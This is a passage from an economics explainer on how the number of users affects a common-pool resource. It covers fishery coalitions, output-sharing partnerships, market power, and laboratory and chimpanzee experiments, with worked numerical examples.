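In the version of the fish war where a depleted stock may vanish for good, Walker and colleagues found that full agreement can be stable for any number of countries. This happens when one country's departure would reduce the stock so much that the countries still competing would immediately catch the remaining fish, before the stock collapsed anyway. The country that left would then have nothing to catch, so no country leaves.

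The result depends on comparing steady states. When Walker and colleagues also counted the fish that the departing country catches while the stock collapses, full agreement was stable only for two countries, and only if they were patient enough and the stock grew slowly enough. Fear of collapse thus seems a weak basis for cooperation among many users, because the user who triggers the collapse also gets a share of the last big catch.

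### Closing the agreement or closing the pool

Members of an agreement sometimes try to protect it by restricting who may join. On its own this does little, because in these models the problem is members leaving, and it can even reduce members' rents. If a ninth user arrives at the running example's pool and joins a full agreement, each member's rent falls from 40.5 to 36. If the eight members turn the newcomer away and the newcomer harvests anyway, each member's rent falls to 18.

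A stricter rule is unanimity, under which the agreement takes effect only if every intended member takes part. Ekerhovd found that an agreement among all the coastal states in the Atlantic blue whiting fishery was unstable under exclusive membership, in which the members decide whom to admit, but stable under unanimity. In the running example, a user who left a unanimous agreement would see their earnings fall from 40.5 to 16 instead of rising to 144. But if someone did leave, the remaining seven would earn 20.6 each by keeping the agreement and 16 by dissolving it, so they would be tempted to break their own rule.

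Barring non-members from the pool itself is more effective. The 1995 agreement reserves fishing for states that join the regional organisation or follow its rules. According to Pintassilgo and colleagues, who ran the simulations with unequal costs, it has not always been clear what members could do about states that fished regardless. They consider the outlook for these organisations bleak unless members can stop such states. Geography can also help some countries keep an agreement. In a 2011 model described in the survey by Pintassilgo and colleagues, this happens if the high seas are small compared with national waters and the fish do not move around much.

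### Members who look further ahead

The stability test assumes that a user who leaves expects everyone else to stay put, which is odd in a model where everyone else also wants to leave. Game theorists call users farsighted if they work out where a chain of departures would end before starting one.

Suppose seven of the eight users have an agreement and one member considers leaving. The remaining six would earn 13.5 each, less than the 16 they would get with no agreement, so they would leave too and everyone would earn 16. A farsighted member therefore stays and earns 20.6. If all eight users have an agreement, however, a farsighted member leaves to earn 144, because the other seven would hold together. Farsighted users therefore end up with an agreement of seven and one permanent free rider, which reaches 89 per cent efficiency.

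By the same reasoning, an agreement among all users of this pool holds for up to four users. In a group of 20, 17 stay in the agreement and efficiency is 64 per cent. In a group of 100, 92 stay in and efficiency is 36 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if nobody cooperates. Breton and Keoula (2012) applied farsighted reasoning to the fish war and also found more cooperation than the usual test allows.

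Users don't need this much foresight if they write the critical number into the agreement. Long (2009) studied treaties that come into force only when enough countries have signed. If the countries choose the threshold so that members do no worse than they would without a treaty, everyone joins when there are up to four countries, and more than 80 per cent join when there are more. In the running example the threshold would be seven. The threshold works because each of the seven members knows that the agreement ends if they leave. It doesn't settle which user stays out as the eighth. The outsider gets 144 and each member gets 20.6, so everyone has a reason to delay signing and hope that the others go first.

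A coalition could also announce its harvest before the outsiders choose theirs. Long and Flaaten (2011) found that full agreement is then stable for up to four countries and that some partial agreement is always stable in larger groups. With eight users, five would cooperate, but they would together claim 36 tokens, the optimum for the whole group, so that the other three would harvest less. Those three would still add another 27. Each coalition member would earn 16.2 instead of 16, and the pool's efficiency would rise only from 39.5 to 44 per cent.

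## Can more users ever be better for the commons?

So far, success has meant what the harvesters earn. A sole owner of a plain pool does best by that measure, and every newcomer makes things worse. But that measure leaves out the people who eat the fish. If Ines were the only person supplying a town, she would hold back fish to keep the price up, and the town would be better off with a second boat in the bay. More users can even help the harvesters as a group, if the newcomers join as partners who split the catch with someone already fishing.

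### Boats that sell to the same town

Suppose the town buys fish only from these boats. A day's fishing still lands 13 crates minus the total number of days that all the boats fish. The price of a crate starts at 13 euros and drops by 20 cents for each crate landed, and a day at sea costs 49 euros. The gain to everyone is the boats' profit plus the buyers' gain, which is what the fish is worth to the buyers minus what they pay for it. If each boat maximizes its own profit, the results are as follows.

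| Boats | Total days | Crates landed | Price per crate | Boats' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 19.6 | €9.10 | €93 | €39 | 86% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 26.7 | €7.70 | €79 | €72 | 98% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 30.0 | €7.00 | €63 | €90 | 100% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 32.9 | €6.40 | €43 | €108 | 99% |
| 10 | 3.8 | 35.0 | €6.00 | €23 | €123 | 95% |
| No limit | 4.2 | 37.1 | €5.60 | €0 | €137 | 90% |

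With three boats, the total amount of fishing is best for the boats and the town together. The boats fish three days in total. At that point, a little extra fishing lands crates at a rate of 10 a day, worth 70 euros, and costs 49 euros a day, a gain of 21 euros a day. It also reduces the catch on each of the three days already fished, at a rate of one crate per extra day. That is a loss of 21 euros, so the boats and the town together gain nothing from more fishing. The extra fish also lowers the price, which costs the boats 42 euros on their 30 crates, but the buyers save the same 42 euros, so this loss should not count against more fishing.

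Together the boats lose 63 euros, of which only the 21 caused by crowding is a loss to society. If there are three boats, each bears a third of the 63, or 21 euros, and so stops fishing at the point that is best for society. A single boat bears all 63 and stops too early, while one of ten bears 6.30 and fishes too long. The best number of boats is their total loss divided by the part caused by crowding, here 63/21, or three. If the town could buy fish from elsewhere at a fixed price, the price effect would vanish and the best number would be one.

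In 1986, Richard Cornes, Charles Mason and Todd Sandler established the general result that the right degree of market power can completely eliminate the overuse of a commons. *Optimal completeness of property rights on renewable resources* (Croutzet and Lasserre, 2017) summarises the result this way and traces the idea to Harold Hotelling's work of 1931. The result applies only where a fairly small number of users supply most of a market, which is plausible for an oil field or a local speciality but much less so for villagers who sell a little cod into a world market.

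It also changes the effect of an agreement among harvesters. If the three boats merged their interests, as the coalitions in the previous section try to do, they would fish a total of 1.7 days and the total gain would drop to 86 per cent. Mason and Phillips (1997), in *Mitigating the Tragedy of the Commons through Cooperation*, studied such cooperation in experimental markets with two to five firms, where each firm's costs rose with the whole industry's output. Cooperation raised the socially optimal number of firms when harvests raised costs only within the same period, but not when they also raised costs in later periods.

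### A best number that moves

When a fishery's stock changes from year to year, the balance between high prices and crowding changes too. If the fish in the bay thin out, so that a day's fishing lands 10 crates instead of 13 before accounting for crowding, the same calculation puts the best number of boats at about 1.9 instead of three. In *The Optimal Number of Firms in the Commons*, Mason and Polasky (1997) analyzed the general case, with crowding today and higher harvesting costs tomorrow. They found that the best number of firms typically changes over time, so no fixed number gives the best outcome throughout. A single firm is best only in special circumstances.

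Mason and Polasky also found that the best number of firms depends on how the firms plan. If they follow fixed plans, the best number in the long run is the same as in a one-period game, but it is generally different if they respond to the stock. A regulator who calculated the right number of licences from a single season's figures could therefore be wrong even after the stock had settled.

For resources that do not renew themselves, such as oil or groundwater that refills very slowly, one would expect the best number of firms to fall over time. *Too Many or Too Few?*, from Rennes School of Business, explains that high prices are the main problem while the resource is plentiful, and overuse is the main problem once it is scarce. But Luca Colombo, Paola Labrecciosa and Leo Simon found in 2023 that if extraction gets more expensive as the stock shrinks, the two problems can change in the same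 proportion, and the best number of firms then stays constant. A regulator could reach that number with a single licence fee, equal to the future profits each firm would earn if exactly that number entered. Proportional change is a demanding condition, and the calculation leaves out conservation and the distribution of income.

Adding firms can also lower the total cost of production. *On the Optimal Number of Firms in the Commons* (Dragone, Lambertini and colleagues, 2012) models firms that each have a cost of c times the square of their output, so dividing the same output among more firms reduces the total cost. The industry's own profit is then highest with 1 + 2c firms, which is at least two whenever c is one half or more. The groundwater model, in which the farmers' best total rose with their number, is a similar case.

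If the number of firms cannot be changed, Croutzet and Lasserre suggest adjusting the property rights instead. They let the strength of these rights vary from none to complete, and find that the fewer firms there are, the weaker the rights should be. A little poaching by rivals then makes up for the firms' reluctance to supply the market. This result is about efficiency and assumes that the regulator knows the demand for fish and how the catch responds to effort. An agency seems very unlikely to leave its rules half enforced on purpose because of such estimates, but the result suggests that weak enforcement is not always a failure.

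### Sharing the catch but not the work

The other way more users can help is through output-sharing partnerships, and it does not depend on prices. Each member of a partnership pays for their own effort, but the members split their combined harvest equally. This normally makes members lazy, since one who works harder bears the whole cost and keeps only part of the proceeds. In a commons, where people work too hard, some laziness is useful. The economist Stephan Schott proposed using it this way in 2001.

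Let N users divide into G partnerships of m members each, and let X_g be the total effort of partnership g. Leaving out what a user earns on tokens kept, member i of that partnership earns

(1/m) · X_g · (a − bX) − w · x_i.

One more unit of effort adds a − bX − bX_g to the partnership's harvest, of which i gets 1/m, and costs i the full w. So i stops when

a − bX − bX_g = mw.

There is one such equation for each partnership. Adding up all G of them, and using the fact that the partnerships' efforts sum to X, gives G(a − bX) − bX = Gmw, and therefore

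X = (G/(G + 1)) · (a − mw)/b.

This is the total that G independent users would harvest if effort cost them mw instead of w. The partnerships reduce overuse both by leaving fewer competitors and by effectively raising the cost of each person's effort.

In the running example, eight users can pair up in four partnerships, form two partnerships of four, or all join one.

| Partnerships | Tokens per user | Total harvest | Rent per user | Efficiency |
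|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of one | 8 | 64 | 16 | 39.5% |
| 4 of two | 5.2 | 41.6 | 39.5 | 97.6% |
| 2 of four | 1 | 8 | 16 | 39.5% |
| 1 of eight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Pairs come close to the optimum of 36 tokens. Partnerships of four harvest only 8 in total, which is as far below the optimum as the 64 tokens of independent users are above it, so the two arrangements are equally efficient. In a single partnership of eight, nobody harvests anything, because a token costs 5 and returns its owner at most 23/8, or 2.9.

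Four independent users would put in 57.6 tokens in total and keep 64 per cent of the available rent. If each takes on a partner, the number of users doubles, but the total put in falls to 41.6 tokens. The pool as a whole is then better used, with rent rising from 207 to 316. Each person gets less, however (39.5 instead of 51.8), so the original four would not take on partners unless they were paid to.

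This effect depends on partners sharing their harvest but not their costs. If each pair split both, it would behave as one owner, like the coalitions in the previous section. Four such pairs would put in 57.6 tokens in total, the same as four independent users.

The scheme also works in large groups. The ideal partnership in this pool has between two and three members, however large the community grows. Ninety-nine users in partnerships of three would keep 98 per cent of the rent, against 4 per cent if they harvested independently. No other arrangement described so far does nearly as well for a large group of selfish people who move only once and make no promises.

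Heintzelman, Salant and Schott (2008), in *Putting Free-Riding to Work*, proved that the total harvest depends only on the number of partnerships, not on how members are divided among them, as long as every partnership is active. The ideal number of partnerships is 1 + (N − 1)w/A, where A is the average return at the optimum. In the running example this is 1 + 7 × 5/14, or 3.5. The number must be whole, so the group has to choose between four partnerships, which give 97.6 per cent of the maximum net return, and three (two with three members and one with two), which give 96.2 per cent.

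Some fishers have arrived at the same arrangement on their own. According to Heintzelman and colleagues, a 1988 census counted 147 groups in Japan whose members pooled their income from fishing. When Jean-Philippe Platteau and Erika Seki interviewed skippers in the glass-shrimp fishery, the skippers said they pooled mainly to avoid crowding at the best fishing spots and secondarily to raise prices. None mentioned steadier incomes. Their reasons therefore included both kinds of effect in this section, though higher prices benefit the skippers at the expense of people who buy shrimp.

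### What happened in the laboratory

Schott, Buckley and colleagues (2007), in *Output sharing in partnerships as a common pool resource management instrument*, tested the idea with groups of twelve and found that players harvested efficiently when the partnerships were of the ideal size. The same four researchers and Jingjing Zhang then ran a much larger experiment to see whether this holds when players can communicate. *The Effects of Communication on the Partnership Solution to the Commons* (Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, 2018) covers 576 participants at McMaster University in Canada, including those from nine of the earlier sessions. Groups of twelve played 15 paid rounds. Each player had 28 tokens a round, worth 3.25 each outside the pool, and the pool yielded 32.5X − 0.09375X², where X was the group's total tokens in the pool. The optimal total was 156 tokens and the selfish equilibrium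 was 288. In theory, three partnerships of four would put in exactly the optimal amount.

In some sessions, players could chat by text before each round, either with all eleven others or with only three. The partnerships stayed the same throughout some sessions, while in others the computer reshuffled them after every round.

| Sharing | Who could talk | Average total harvest | Efficiency at that total |
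|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 284 | 32% |
| None | All twelve | 263 | 53% |
| Fixed partnerships | Nobody | 150 | 99.9% |
| Fixed partnerships | Partners | 228 | 79% |
| Fixed partnerships | Partners, and all twelve | 211 | 88% |
| Reshuffled partnerships | Partners | 187 | 96% |
| Reshuffled partnerships | Groups unrelated to the partnerships | 167 | 99.5% |

The efficiencies here are slightly too high because they are calculated from average harvests, and harvests that vary around an average lose a little more rent than harvests that stay at it.

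When partners could not talk, the theory was almost exactly right. Once they could, they urged each other to work, and the free riding that had been protecting the pool largely disappeared. If the partners in each group cooperated perfectly, the three groups would act like three owners and harvest 234 tokens in total. The fixed partnerships that could talk harvested 228. Talk helps in most commons games because it lets people agree to hold back, but here it helped each group of four act together against the other eight players.

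Reshuffling weakened this effect, since partners who will not meet again have less reason to keep their promises. The effect nearly vanished when people talked to one group and shared their catch with another. Buckley and colleagues draw a parallel with two fishing communities in Tonga. Fishers on 'Uiha share within fixed groups, while those on Lofanga share within random groups and catch significantly more per unit of effort. The comparison fits the experiment, but the two communities will also differ in other ways.

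Talk among all twelve players, on its own, cut the harvest of independent users by only 8 per cent, when the optimum required a cut of 45 per cent. Sharing without talk was far more effective, and even fixed partnerships weakened by private conversation did better than general discussion without sharing.

If partners will talk to each other, as most fishers who share a harbour will, the remedy is fewer, larger partnerships. Two groups of six that cooperate internally would harvest 208 tokens, an efficiency of 89 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for three groups of four. Without talk, two groups of six would harvest only 92 tokens, an efficiency of 83 per cent. The right size therefore depends on how well the partners cooperate, which a regulator can hardly measure.

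*Experimental Departures from Self-Interest When Competing Partnerships Share Output* (Cherry, Salant and Uler, 2013) reports a separate experiment in which the theory also predicted the direction of every change correctly. Players differed from the exact predictions, but always towards the social optimum, so partnerships of the wrong size may do less damage in practice than the formula implies.

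### Would partnerships form by themselves?

In the running example, each of the eight users earns 39.5 when they work in pairs. If one user leaves to harvest alone, the former partner is left alone too, and the total that all eight put in rises to 50 tokens. The two lone harvesters now put in 22 tokens each and earn 121 each, while the six people still in pairs put in one token each and earn 5.5. Lone harvesters gain from the low effort of people in partnerships and have no partner whose low effort reduces their own earnings. The other six therefore have reason to split up as well, and once they do, everyone is back to earning 16.

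Heintzelman and colleagues studied this as a two-stage game in which people first choose a partnership and then choose how hard to work. They assumed that partnerships cannot refuse anyone. People leave larger partnerships for smaller ones, where there is less free riding, so in a stable arrangement partnership sizes differ by at most one member. People may still be tempted to work alone, and whether they do depends on how much harder the work is without a team.

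In their example, twelve people use a pool equivalent to one with a = 19, b = 1 and w = 3. Four partnerships of three would obtain the full rent of 64, but they are stable only if a person working alone gets at most 39 per cent as much done per hour as someone in a team. If the figure is 56 per cent, the partnerships of three break up, but six pairs are stable and obtain 54, roughly three times what twelve independent users would get.

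Partnerships will last by themselves where the work requires a crew, as whaling does, or where a contract or licensing rule stops people from leaving to compete with their old partners. Otherwise, they will probably need an authority that allows only partnerships to use the resource. Even where nobody can work alone, several different numbers of partnerships can be stable. If users are identical, they all earn the most under the ideal number, so Heintzelman and colleagues argue that someone only has to suggest it publicly. In two-player experiments they cite, participants followed such a recommendation 98 per cent of the time when following it was in everyone's interest.

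Users also have a reason to prefer partnerships to a tax. A tax of 6.30 per token would make eight independent users harvest exactly as much as four pairs do, but each user would pay about 33 of their 39.5 in earnings as tax. Unless the government returned the money, each would keep less than 7, compared with 16 without regulation.

### Getting the size right

The best partnership size depends on the cost of effort relative to its return. If fuel became cheaper and w fell from 5 to 2.5 in the running example, the optimum would rise to 41 tokens, but pairs would together put in 57.6 and efficiency would drop to 84 per cent. Partnerships of four, which did very badly at the higher cost, would reach 97.6 per cent. If effort cost nothing, partners would have no reason to shirk, and only a single partnership of everyone would reach the optimum. A community whose costs or prices swing from year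 to year would have to keep changing the size of its partnerships to stay efficient.

Partners who can see how hard each of them works have more flexibility, because they can divide part of the catch according to effort. By Heintzelman and colleagues' formula, a single partnership of all eight users in the running example would reach the optimum of 36 tokens exactly if it split about 64 per cent of the harvest equally and 36 per cent in proportion to effort. If fuel prices changed, the group could adjust the percentages. But this variant loses the scheme's main advantage, that nobody has to monitor anybody, and a group that can observe everyone's effort could limit it directly instead.

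The calculations also assume that all users are alike. Heintzelman and colleagues consider a pool where some members find the work so burdensome that they never do any. These idle members dilute the rewards of those who work, so the community needs more and smaller partnerships than before. If the members who find the work harder do some of it, the community can't reach the optimum, which requires the others to do all the work, though it may still get close. The two kinds of member would also disagree about the number of partnerships. Idle members would want more than the ideal number, because that would raise a harvest they share without working, and working members would want fewer.

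## What do laboratory groups of different sizes do with a shared pool?

Eight selfish users of the pool in the running example are predicted to put in 64 tokens in total and keep 39.5 per cent of the best rent. Laboratory groups put in close to that total but keep less of the rent. In the design that Walker and colleagues introduced in 1990, groups of eight who could not talk kept 34 per cent of the rent when each player had 10 tokens and 21 per cent when each had 25. Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, compared this design with one of their own. They report that the total moved towards the equilibrium in both versions, and faster in the version with 10 tokens.

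A group can come close to the predicted total and still miss the predicted efficiency because rent falls steeply near the equilibrium. At 64 tokens, one more token reduces the group's rent by about 14, or 4 per cent of the maximum. A group that put in 68 tokens every round would be four tokens above the prediction but would earn only 21 per cent of the maximum rent. Players with 25 tokens each can also lose far more than players with 10. If all eight put all their tokens into the pool for one round, the group's loss would equal about half the maximum rent with 10 tokens each and nearly twenty times the maximum with 25.

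This complicates any comparison between group sizes, because a larger group with the same number of tokens per player has more tokens to waste. In the Canadian experiments on partnerships, twelve players who neither shared nor talked put in 284 tokens on average, close to the equilibrium of 288, and kept about 32 per cent of the rent. By the formula, efficiency should fall from 39.5 to 28.4 per cent when the number of users rises from eight to twelve. The twelve players' efficiency was actually 2 points lower than in the Indiana version with 10 tokens and 11 points higher than in the version with 25. The number of tokens per player made more difference than four extra players. To see the effect of group size, an experimenter has to vary it and change as little else as possible. Walker and colleagues were already varying group size in 1989.

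### When nobody knows how much the pool holds

In the request game with a known pool, a large group has as good an equilibrium as a small one, since everyone can ask for an equal share. This changes when the players do not know how much there is. Suppose the pool is equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to β, and the players ask for R in total. The pool then covers their requests with probability 1 − R/β, so a player who asks for r_i can expect

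r_i · (1 − R/β).

Asking for one more unit brings in 1 − R/β on average, but it also lowers the chance that the player gets anything, which costs r_i/β. A selfish player stops where the two are equal, at r_i = β − R. All N players reach the same answer, so R = N(β − R), and

R = Nβ/(N + 1).

This is the total from the investment game, with β in place of (a − w)/b. The best total is β/2, and efficiency is again 4N/(N + 1)². Because players don't know the size of the pool, each extra unit they request slightly raises the risk that everybody gets nothing. The player who requests it bears only part of that risk, just as Ines bears only part of the crowding she causes.

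The result depends on how uncertain the pool is. Experimenters have typically compared a wide range of possible sizes with a narrow one around the same average. If the pool holds between 400 and 600, a group that asks for 400 is certain to get it. With β equal to 600, the formula still gives the selfish total as long as the result is at least 400.

| Players | Selfish total, pool of 0 to 1,000 | Chance that the pool covers it | Efficiency | Selfish total, pool of 400 to 600 | Chance that the pool covers it | Efficiency |
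|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 667 | 33% | 88.9% | 400 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 750 | 25% | 75.0% | 450 | 75% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 833 | 17% | 55.6% | 500 | 50% | 62.5% |

With the narrow range, players have a reason to gamble in a group of three but not in a pair. A little uncertainty that is harmless to a pair can therefore make a group of five lose more than a third of what they could get from the pool.

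Budescu, Suleiman and Rapoport (1995) ran one-shot request games with groups of two, three and five, keeping the average pool the same. They mainly studied games in which players made requests one after another, and found that those who went first took more. When everyone asked at once, larger groups asked for more and overdrew the pool more often, as the formula predicts. The effect of uncertainty itself is well established. In a review of 123 commons experiments from 1980 to 2021, harvests rose in all sixteen that made the size of the pool uncertain. Players also tended to overestimate how much the pool held.

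Other experimenters told players the size of the pool but varied whether they knew the number of players. Au and Ngai (2003) told some participants that their group had five members and others that it was equally likely to have any number from three to seven. De Kwaadsteniet, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) compared a known group size of five with one that could be anything from two to eight. In both experiments, players who were unsure of the group's size took less.

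Self-interest does not easily explain this. If the size of the pool is known and the group could have anywhere from three to seven members, everyone does best by requesting one-seventh of the pool, because if all requested more, the risk of overdrawing would lower their average earnings. But a selfish player who expected the others to request a seventh would request three-sevenths, which the pool can cover if the group has five members or fewer. Participants seem instead to have allowed for a large group. Real users of a commons often do not know how many others there are, and in these two experiments not knowing made people more careful.

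### Two, five and ten users of a groundwater pool

The Indiana study *Appropriation Externalities in the Commons* also reports an experiment in which students from introductory economics courses played its groundwater game in pairs and in groups of five. They ordered tokens for ten rounds, then for ten more in new groups. Each token anyone in the group ordered raised the price of the next one by a cent, and the price returned to its starting level each round, as in a pool that refills. At the equilibrium, pairs would reach 94.5 per cent efficiency and groups of five 79.3 per cent.

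Pairs and groups of five both did much worse than the equilibrium predicted, so the predicted gap of 15 points between them is a poor guide to how much harm three extra people do. Beginners did particularly badly, and even honours students had very low efficiency when they were new to the game. After the first groups of five had low results, the experimenters ran more sessions of that size, for a total of sixteen series with groups of five and six with pairs. Experienced players did better. Those who returned had ordered more and earned less in their first session than those who did not, so the improvement did not come from only the good players returning.

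In another treatment, pairs played a game in which costs carried over, so every token ordered made all later tokens more expensive. The best plan was for each player to order six tokens a round for ten rounds. Selfish players would order about 34 each in the first round, 16 in the second and 8 in the third, and stop by the seventh. The predicted efficiency was 76.1 per cent, so in theory carrying costs over lowers a pair's efficiency slightly more than adding three people does when the pool refills. The players came close to the prediction. One possible reason is that beginners tend to order too much at the start, and the equilibrium in this game already includes heavy early ordering.

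The laboratory half of the 1997 groundwater study by Gardner and colleagues is a better test of group size, because groups of five and ten used the same aquifer. The experimenters gave five players twenty rounds and ten players ten rounds, which kept the best possible group earnings at 219 dollars. The best plan for each person was then the same in both conditions, two tokens a round until the water was no longer worth pumping. The participants were graduate students and advanced undergraduates in economics, and one group of each size was made up of people who had played before.

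A third condition kept ten players but allowed each to pump at most 25 tokens over the whole game. This limit was above both the 20 that the best plan required and the 22 that a selfish player would pump at equilibrium, so in theory it should have had no effect.

| | Ten users | Five users | Ten users, each limited to 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted efficiency | 59% | 62% | 59% |
| Efficiency of each group | 40%, 18%, 32% | 38%, 42%, 53% | 57%, 59%, 45% |
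| Average efficiency | 30% | 44% | 54% |
| Rounds until the water ran out, on average | 3 | 6.3 | 4.7 |

Halving the number of users from ten to five raised efficiency by 14 points, compared with the 3 that theory predicted. Players in the larger groups were no greedier, ordering about 16 tokens each in the first round, compared with 17 in groups of five. But at those rates, a group of ten uses up 82 per cent of the water worth pumping in a single round, while a group of five uses 43 per cent. Water is worth most in small amounts, so the smaller groups, which still had some left for later rounds, earned more from it.

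The evidence is weak because each condition had only three groups. The best group of ten did slightly better than the worst group of five, and if group size made no difference, chance would produce a ranking of the groups at least this favourable to the small ones one time in ten. The individual limits also helped more than halving the number of users, although they were too loose to restrain a player who followed the equilibrium and stopped only players who would have pumped far more than that.

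### Markets as commons

Economists have run many experiments on markets with a few competing firms, and one common design is a commons game under another name. Suppose each firm decides how much to sell, and the price falls by one for every unit that anyone sells. If the price of the first unit is A, each unit costs c to make and the firms sell Q in total, a firm that sells q_i earns

q_i · (A − c − Q).

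A user of the quadratic pool earns x_i · (a − w − bX) in rent. A firm's profit has the same form, with price in place of the average return. A new firm brings no new customers, so the market corresponds to a fixed pool, and the firms' joint profit should fall as their number grows, exactly as rent does, from 88.9 per cent of the maximum with two firms to 55.6 per cent with five.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) ran such markets with two to five firms. Some pairs cooperated, and pairs on average sold less than the equilibrium amount. Markets became more competitive as firms were added, and firms in the larger markets tended to sell more than the equilibrium amount. Group size therefore mattered more than the formula for selfish players predicts.

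The success of pairs in market experiments is hard to reconcile with the results of the Indiana pairs, who did worse than selfish players would. Low stakes may partly explain the difference. In the Indiana game without carry-over, the equilibrium was so close to the optimum that perfect cooperation would have earned each member of a pair only about 50 US cents extra over ten rounds. Two people have little reason to work out a joint plan for that amount, and ordinary mistakes can easily cost more. Players in market experiments may also feel less obliged to hold back, because they think of the others as competing firms rather than neighbours. If so, cooperation should be harder in those experiments at every group size.

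### Stocks that recover and ditches that need upkeep

Allison and Messick (1985) gave groups of three and groups of six a pool that partly refilled after each round, so taking too much early left less for later. The groups of three kept their pool going longer and earned substantially more. The gap narrowed with practice, particularly for people who had first harvested from a pool of their own. People cannot learn whether to trust others by practising alone, so some of the larger groups' difficulty must have come from not understanding how the stock behaved. Allison and Messick's explanation is that members of a large group cannot easily see how their own harvest affects the resource. When six people harvest at once, each can infer little about the effect of their own choice from a fall in the stock.

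A related illusion may also contribute. Kerr (1989), as described in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002), found that members of small groups in public goods experiments felt more able to affect the result even when group size made no difference to their influence. This feeling only sometimes affected what they did. Kopelman and colleagues also cite evidence that people in small groups care more about dividing things equally, which would help in a request game, where an equal division is the obvious way to avoid overdrawing.

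Brewer and Kramer (1986) presented the same choice in two ways. Some participants decided how much to take from a common pool, and others decided how much of what they already held to give to the group. The payoffs were equivalent, since keeping a unit had the same effect as taking one. Group size made no difference to choices about taking, but when the choice was about giving, people in large groups kept more for themselves. Incentives cannot explain this difference, so how people understand the situation must help determine whether group size matters.

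Janssen, Anderies and Joshi (2011) studied an irrigation problem with groups of two and five. Players first contributed to shared infrastructure, which determined how much water there would be, and then took water in turn from the top of the canal down. Average earnings were very similar at both sizes. A larger group has fewer chances to go wrong in this game than in the others, because people who take water in turn can fit their request to what is left, while people who ask all at once have to guess. Extra users also contribute to the canal. The result therefore does not show that extra users would be harmless on a pasture that needs no infrastructure.

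A group can also be made smaller during the game. In an experiment by Blount White (1994), summarised by Kopelman and colleagues, each participant played a company drawing on a dwindling water supply. In half the groups, a company could name a price for giving up its water, and the others could chip in to buy it out. These groups' water lasted no longer than the other groups' did, and they consumed significantly more in the later rounds. The buyouts did not help because participants changed their behaviour in anticipation of them. Participants said afterwards that they had tried to take as much as possible and then get someone to buy them out. Blount White suggested that those who paid may have thought of the money as buying the right to consume more.

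### Groups that can talk

Pavitt and Broomell (2016) had groups of three to eight people harvest a regenerating pool and let them talk between rounds. They found no significant link between group size and either how long the pool lasted or how much the group earned. They assumed that larger groups would have emptied their pools faster without talk, but did not test this. Talk may therefore have removed a disadvantage of larger groups, or larger groups may not have had a disadvantage in the first place.

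In the Canadian experiment with twelve players, general discussion cut the harvest by only 8 per cent, while in the Indiana groups of eight, face-to-face talk raised efficiency to 99 per cent when each player had 10 tokens. To test whether the number of players explained the difference, Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2017), in *Do the Number of Appropriators from the Commons Matter*, ran the Canadian game again with eight players, in four sessions with talk and four without. The smaller groups did not restrain their harvests after talking as the Indiana groups had, and Buckley and colleagues concluded that the number of players may not be an important reason for the difference.

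The twelve players also had a motive to cooperate. According to the 2014 comparison by Buckley and colleagues, selfish play in their game left the group with 52 per cent of the best total earnings, including what the tokens earned outside the pool. In the Indiana games it left 73 or 85 per cent, so the Canadian players had more to gain from an agreement. They could have gained even if only some of them had joined. If eight had kept to 13 tokens each and the other four had put in all they had, the eight would have earned a rent of 117 each instead of the 54 from selfish play, and the group would have kept 85 per cent of the available rent.

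Two other differences seem more promising as explanations. The Indiana players met face to face, while the Canadian players typed messages in a chat room. Kopelman and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma study by Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1998) in which both forms of communication worked equally well in simple tasks, but talking face to face produced more cooperation in complex ones. The investment game is complex because players have to find the best total on a curved payoff function before they can agree to it. Buckley and colleagues also suspect that the way experimenters present the game affects how well people understand it. If these explanations are right, a village meeting of two hundred people may cooperate better than an online forum of twenty, but none of these experiments was large enough to test this.

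### Four chimpanzees and a pool of yoghurt

An experiment with chimpanzees gave the opposite of the usual result. Sutherland, Haun and Sánchez-Amaro (2026), in *Chimpanzee groups achieve sustainable resource use in a common-pool resource dilemma*, tested 15 chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo in 17 pairs and 7 groups of four. The apes could eat yoghurt by dipping sticks into a bowl, but the same sticks held up a lid. If the apes removed every stick, the lid sank over about ten seconds and shut off the yoghurt for the rest of the trial. There was one stick for each ape, so at least one had to go without for the others to keep eating.

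Groups of four apes kept the bowl open for an average of 168 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for pairs, although Sutherland and colleagues had expected the groups of four to do worse. In groups of four, the bowl tended to stay open longer when the highest-ranking ape held the sticks for a smaller share of the time. The apes did not take turns or share sticks, so the ape that held back usually got less to eat.

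Part of the difference arises because four sticks take longer to remove than two. If every ape took its stick at a random moment, the last of four sticks would go on average 39 per cent later than the last of two. The researchers measured this more directly with a version that had no lid, so that taking the last stick did no harm. The last stick then went after 82 seconds in groups of four and 44 seconds in pairs. With the lid, the times were 165 and 56 seconds. The threat of losing the yoghurt doubled the time in groups of four but raised it by only about a quarter in pairs, where the increase was too small to be certain of.

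The task also becomes easier as the group grows, because only one ape has to hold back, whether there are two apes or four. If 30 per cent of chimpanzees were willing to go without, 51 per cent of pairs and 76 per cent of groups of four would contain at least one such ape. But in the investment game, one person who holds back achieves little if seven others do not. Sutherland and colleagues found this explanation incomplete, since pairs that included the best-performing apes still did not last as long as the best groups of four. They suggest that chimpanzees may be more competitive in pairs and more cooperative in groups, perhaps because wild groups have to defend territory together. They also point out that four apes had to feed closer together in the same space. The same 15 apes appeared in many of the groups, so the results may reflect a few individuals in one zoo.

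A human commons can work like the yoghurt bowl. If a fishing ground recovers as long as one bay stays closed, or a spring survives as long as one family leaves its pump off, a larger community has more people who might volunteer. In most of the pools in the earlier sections, however, every unit taken adds to the harm.

### How to read a count of seven studies

The review of 123 commons experiments found seven studies that varied group size. Five found no significant effect, and in the other two, by Allison and Messick and by Budescu and colleagues, larger groups did worse. The reviewers call the evidence surprisingly weak and conclude that the disadvantage of larger groups is not insurmountable within the range experimenters usually study. Two decades earlier, Kopelman and colleagues had called the better cooperation of small groups a "much-replicated tendency". Their claim covers social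 dilemmas in general, including Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods, while the newer review covers only games about harvesting from a pool, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

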